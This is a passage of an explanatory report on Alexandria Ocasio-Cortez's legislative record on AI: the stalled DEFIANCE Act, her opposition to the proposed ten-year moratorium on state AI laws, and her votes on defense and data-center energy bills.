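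In July 2026 Politico reported that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to avoid giving her a victory before a possible 2028 presidential run. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays the account, which came from four unnamed people working on the legislation. They were well placed to know but also had a reason to embarrass the leadership into holding a vote.

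Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, called the bill "very important" and said he was talking to Lee about it, but gave no timetable. Speaker Johnson told reporters that he supported the bill but was unsure where it stood in committee, according to Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*. The Senate's bill is at the desk and Johnson can call it up without the committee, so its status in committee does not explain the delay. Lee said she had "growing concern" about the holdup. She was quoted as saying of the motive, "I do not think, on any level, that should be a barrier". As the bill's lead Republican, she has less partisan reason than Ocasio-Cortez to criticize the leadership.

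Ocasio-Cortez first pointed to Jordan. According to DeFrank, she went further on July 30 and said people had told her staff, "This can't move because it has her name on it." She was describing her bills in general, not DEFIANCE specifically, and said it had happened under Democratic majorities too.

A stall in the House is weak evidence of anyone's motive. TAKE IT DOWN also passed the Senate in 2024 and failed to become law that year, although a Republican wrote it. But in 2025 the House passed it within three months of the Senate, while DEFIANCE has been stalled there since January 2026 despite the Speaker's stated support. The contrast fits Politico's report, but First Lady Melania Trump also campaigned for TAKE IT DOWN.

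Ocasio-Cortez and Paris Hilton renewed the push for the bill at a news conference outside the Capitol on November 17 (photographed by Williams, 2026, in *Capitol Lens*, Roll Call). Hilton told reporters she had asked Congress to act from the same place ten months earlier, CBS News reported. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had become the first AI company to endorse the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement of DEFIANCE Act*. The House had not voted on it as of December 2, according to Semblen. If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in both chambers.

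## Her votes on AI provisions in budget, defense and energy bills

On May 22, 2025, the day after Ocasio-Cortez introduced DEFIANCE, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. She voted no. The bill, H.R. 1, was a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, so Republicans put much of their program into it. *House GOP Pass H.R. 1, The One Big Brutal Bill Act* (Brad Johnson, 2025) recounts that it extended tax cuts and repealed most of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate and health law. Ocasio-Cortez had plenty of reasons unrelated to AI to oppose the bill, so her view of the moratorium is easier to find in the record of a committee meeting the week before.

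### The state AI law moratorium

The moratorium was one subsection of a passage about buying commercial AI to modernize federal computer systems. For ten years after enactment, it barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Hendrix (2025) in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*.

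Inside Global Tech, a law firm's policy blog, lists three main exemptions in the committee's text. States could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. They could enforce requirements that came from federal law, or from general laws that treated AI like other technology with comparable functions. They could also charge reasonable, cost-based fees that applied to AI and other systems alike. So a state could have used its ordinary fraud law against a company that cheated customers with AI, but could not have enforced a safety rule written specifically for chatbots.

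Supporters of the moratorium wanted one national standard. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-led the House AI task force, told the committee that "No one believes that AI should be unregulated" but said regulating it was Congress's job. At a hearing a week later, he said the moratorium would help small companies rather than Big Tech. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he also argued that state legislatures grow attached to the rules they write and then resist a federal law, as he said they had done with privacy. Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said at the same hearing that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves.

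The idea came from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank. In 2024 he proposed a "learning period" modeled on a 1998 law that temporarily barred certain internet taxes. He argued that a pause on new state AI rules would leave existing laws on civil rights, defective products and deceptive practices in force. This fairly answers the charge that people harmed by AI would have no protection. But the House text went beyond a pause on new rules by also blocking enforcement of AI laws that states had already passed.

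It also did not oblige Congress to write the national standard. The ten years would start at enactment, and states would be barred from enforcing their laws even if Congress did nothing. Obernolte said no one wanted the moratorium to last ten years, but the text had no mechanism for ending it sooner. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, supported a pause of two to four years, which would have limited the damage if Congress failed to act.

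Republicans also had to explain why the moratorium was in a budget bill. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, senators can challenge a provision whose budgetary effects are merely incidental to its policy aims, and keeping such a provision takes 60 votes. Obernolte told the committee that the moratorium would "safeguard" $500 million that the bill gave the Commerce Department for AI upgrades. The theory was that differing state laws would slow the commercial AI products the department meant to buy. The link is weak, since the department could spend the money whether or not New York regulated chatbots.

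### The committee vote and her argument

The House Energy and Commerce Committee began work on its part of the bill at 2 p.m. on May 13 and finished 26 hours later. Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, moved to strike the moratorium, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". His amendment failed 24 to 29, according to the committee's record of the meeting, *Full Committee Markup* (2025).

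Inside Global Tech describes the committee's 24 Democrats as united in opposition, so Ocasio-Cortez almost certainly voted to strike. Of all her votes on the budget bill, this one is the most relevant to AI.

News reports give the committee's approval as either 29 to 24 or 30 to 24 because the committee voted separately on four parts of its text. The communications part, which contained the moratorium, passed 29 to 24, as did the parts on energy and the environment. The health part passed 30 to 24. Each part drew 24 noes, so the vote on the communications part is not specific to AI in the way the vote on Pallone's amendment is.

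Ocasio-Cortez explained her position during the meeting by saying of state AI laws that "all of these protections are protections that Congress refuses to take up" and that states were therefore taking on the responsibility, according to WAMC's *Federal GOP-led measure could block New York from implementing AI regulations*. She also repeated the statistic about teenagers and deepfakes that she had used at the TAKE IT DOWN markup five weeks earlier.

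Her main example was New York legislation requiring chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and direct users to support, written by two state legislators from Queens, Kristen Gonzalez and Clyde Vanel. "That would be wiped out," she said. The moratorium would have barred the state from enforcing such a law for ten years, though it would not have repealed it.

She also argued that the moratorium would make Congress less likely to act, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*. She said the AI task force had produced "thoughtful" proposals and that Congress had enacted none of them because of lobbying by the technology industry. In the article's account, she said the task force worked for two years, though it issued its report after ten months.

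Ocasio-Cortez predicted that the moratorium would take pressure off Congress, because companies facing many different state rules have a reason to ask for a single federal one. Obernolte predicted the opposite, because he thought state rules were themselves the obstacle. Neither offered much evidence about AI, but Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, partly conceded her premise when he said that Congress had to do its work on AI and "I'm not saying we have". Guthrie also told Privacy Daily that the moratorium had come from Obernolte and members of the task force, on which she and Obernolte had both served.

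She offered three amendments of her own at the meeting, one to the energy part and two to the health part, and all three failed. They suggest that AI was one of several concerns about the bill for her, and probably not the largest.

### The two votes on H.R. 1

Republicans changed the moratorium before the floor vote. The new text covered state laws that regulated AI "entered into interstate commerce" but exempted laws that imposed criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help preserve enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The exemption addressed part of Ocasio-Cortez's complaint, since states could still have prosecuted people under criminal deepfake laws, but it would not have protected a chatbot safety rule backed only by civil penalties.

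Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium, but the House Rules Committee rejected her attempt. The full House therefore voted only on the whole bill, which passed 215 to 214, with one member voting present. Democrats voted 212 to 0 against it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025), and Johnson notes that those 212 were all the Democrats in the House.

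The Senate then rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, according to a November letter to House members from the AFL-CIO (2025), the federation of American labor unions. On July 3 the House accepted the Senate's version of H.R. 1 by 218 to 214, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 189* (2025). Ocasio-Cortez voted no again. *Budget Reconciliation*, a scorecard from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), records her as voting against the bill but does not specify which of her two votes it scored.

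Ocasio-Cortez voted no both before and after the Senate removed the moratorium, so something else in the bill was enough for her to oppose it. The two votes are only a rough guide to how much the moratorium mattered to her decision, because the Senate changed other parts of the bill too. They also don't show that she cared little about the moratorium, since she could have had several objections, each sufficient by itself.

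Her public comments on July 3 were about health care. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, had voted for the bill and then criticized it. Ocasio-Cortez replied in a post reprinted by Latin Times (2025) that the issue was "the 17 million Americans whose health insurance you're taking away". She did not mention AI in the post.

The House voted 218 to 214 on the budget bill on July 3, when the bill no longer included a ban on state and local AI laws. A no that day was a vote against the budget bill, but the AFL-CIO's scorecard could mislead readers because it counts the vote as one on the ban.

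### Later attempts to override state laws

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn of 2025, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2026, the yearly bill that sets defense policy. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state rules, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the effort. In its letter, the AFL-CIO urged members of Congress to keep any such provision out of the bill, arguing that it would leave states unable to protect workers and the public.

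The attempt to override state AI laws through the defense bill failed before it reached a vote. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision but that leaders were "still looking at other places" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The compromise text contained other AI measures but no override, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A vote on the final 2026 NDAA therefore can't be counted as a vote for or against state AI laws.

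The idea returned in June 2026 in a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would override some state AI laws for three years. Members cannot vote on a draft, and Ocasio-Cortez's 2025 remarks do not show how she would vote on a finished bill. She defended state laws by arguing that Congress had refused to act. That is a strong reason to oppose an override that puts nothing in their place, but a weaker reason to oppose one that comes with comparable federal protections. She did not say at the markup that states should keep their own rules whatever Congress did.

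### Defense bills

Her defense votes are weaker evidence of her views on AI. On July 22, 2026, she voted against the 2027 NDAA, which passed 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Record (2026). MeriTalk reported the total as 219 to 206, but the Record is the better authority because it prints the name of every member who voted. Both report that six Democrats voted for the bill and seven Republicans voted against it. By the Record's count, Ocasio-Cortez was one of 205 Democrats who voted no.

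Democrats had many possible reasons for their votes. The House had added provisions renaming the Department of Defense the Department of War, barring the military's health plan from covering gender-affirming care and making it easier for troops to carry their own guns on bases, according to a trade association's summary, ASA's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. Minutes before the final vote, Ocasio-Cortez also voted to send the bill back to the Armed Services Committee, but that motion named no provision, so it doesn't help explain her final vote.

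A year earlier, in July 2025, she had voted against the 2026 defense appropriations bill, which provides the funding. She opposed defense bills two years in a row, so she was probably objecting to something broader than their AI provisions.

Amendment votes could show more, but House procedure on defense bills hides most members' positions. The amendments to the 2027 bill were numbered up to at least 316. The House grouped many of them into blocs, with up to 40 minutes of debate per bloc and up to ten for a single amendment, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The House passed the first bloc on the 2026 bill by voice vote, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 3838*. Even a roll call on a bloc would combine an AI amendment with unrelated proposals.

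Her own proposal from September 2025 is more informative. She sought an amendment to cancel the Defense Department's contracts with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. This does not show that she opposes military AI in general, because someone could object to those contracts and still accept the military buying AI from other companies.

### The data center bill

The House tends to pass narrow AI bills by wide margins. It passed the AI for Main Street Act 395 to 14 (WTFVote, *AI for Main Street Act*) and the AI for Consumer Product Safety Act 336 to 36 (WTFVote, *AI for Consumer Product Safety Act*). A yes vote on either would therefore reveal little about her.

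Her vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act is more revealing, because she was promoting a much stronger bill at the same time. The act would require state utility regulators to consider a federal standard under which data centers, including those that run AI, pay the full cost of the new power plants and transmission lines they need. Regulators could reject the standard. An earlier version could have applied to any project with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, but the committee narrowed it to data centers, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*.

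Google and Microsoft supported the bill. *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food and Water Watch urged lawmakers to vote against it. Pallone said in June that the bill was "not nearly enough" and called for a national moratorium on new data centers. Kathy Castor of Florida, the bill's lead Democrat, replied that Congress could not "just stop everything now".

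Ocasio-Cortez agreed with Pallone and told Politico that she was "surprised and very encouraged" by his call. She had introduced a bill for a national data center moratorium and was campaigning for it with Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. Her moratorium would halt construction and is unrelated to the moratorium on state AI laws that she opposed in 2025.

She still voted for the weaker bill. The energy subcommittee, where she sits, approved it by voice vote on June 24. The full committee passed it 52 to 0 on July 21, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026), so she either voted yes or did not vote. The House took it up under suspension of the rules on September 16, and her office's *Votes* lists her as voting yes.

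She could easily have cited the environmental groups' opposition as a reason to vote no. Her yes vote suggests that she will accept a modest measure while asking for a much tougher one, as she did when she voted for the TAKE IT DOWN Act and kept pressing for the DEFIANCE Act. The vote is weaker evidence that she thinks the bill will work, since a state can comply by considering the standard and rejecting it.

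In this case her reasons were on record a year before the vote. In September 2025 she announced that the House's energy and water spending bill included a study of how data centers affect household electric bills. She and Castor had led 14 colleagues in requesting it. In her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Secures Department of Energy Study On Impact of AI Data Centers* (2025), she said demand from "Big Tech data centers" could make it harder for people to "keep the lights on". The study was also meant to examine ways to reduce the strain, such as having data centers use less power on hot summer days when demand peaks.

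The announcement does not include her vote on the spending bill, but her request for the study is better evidence of her view than that vote would be. In both cases she was concerned about who pays for the electricity. Neither the study nor the Ratepayer Protection Act would regulate what AI systems do.
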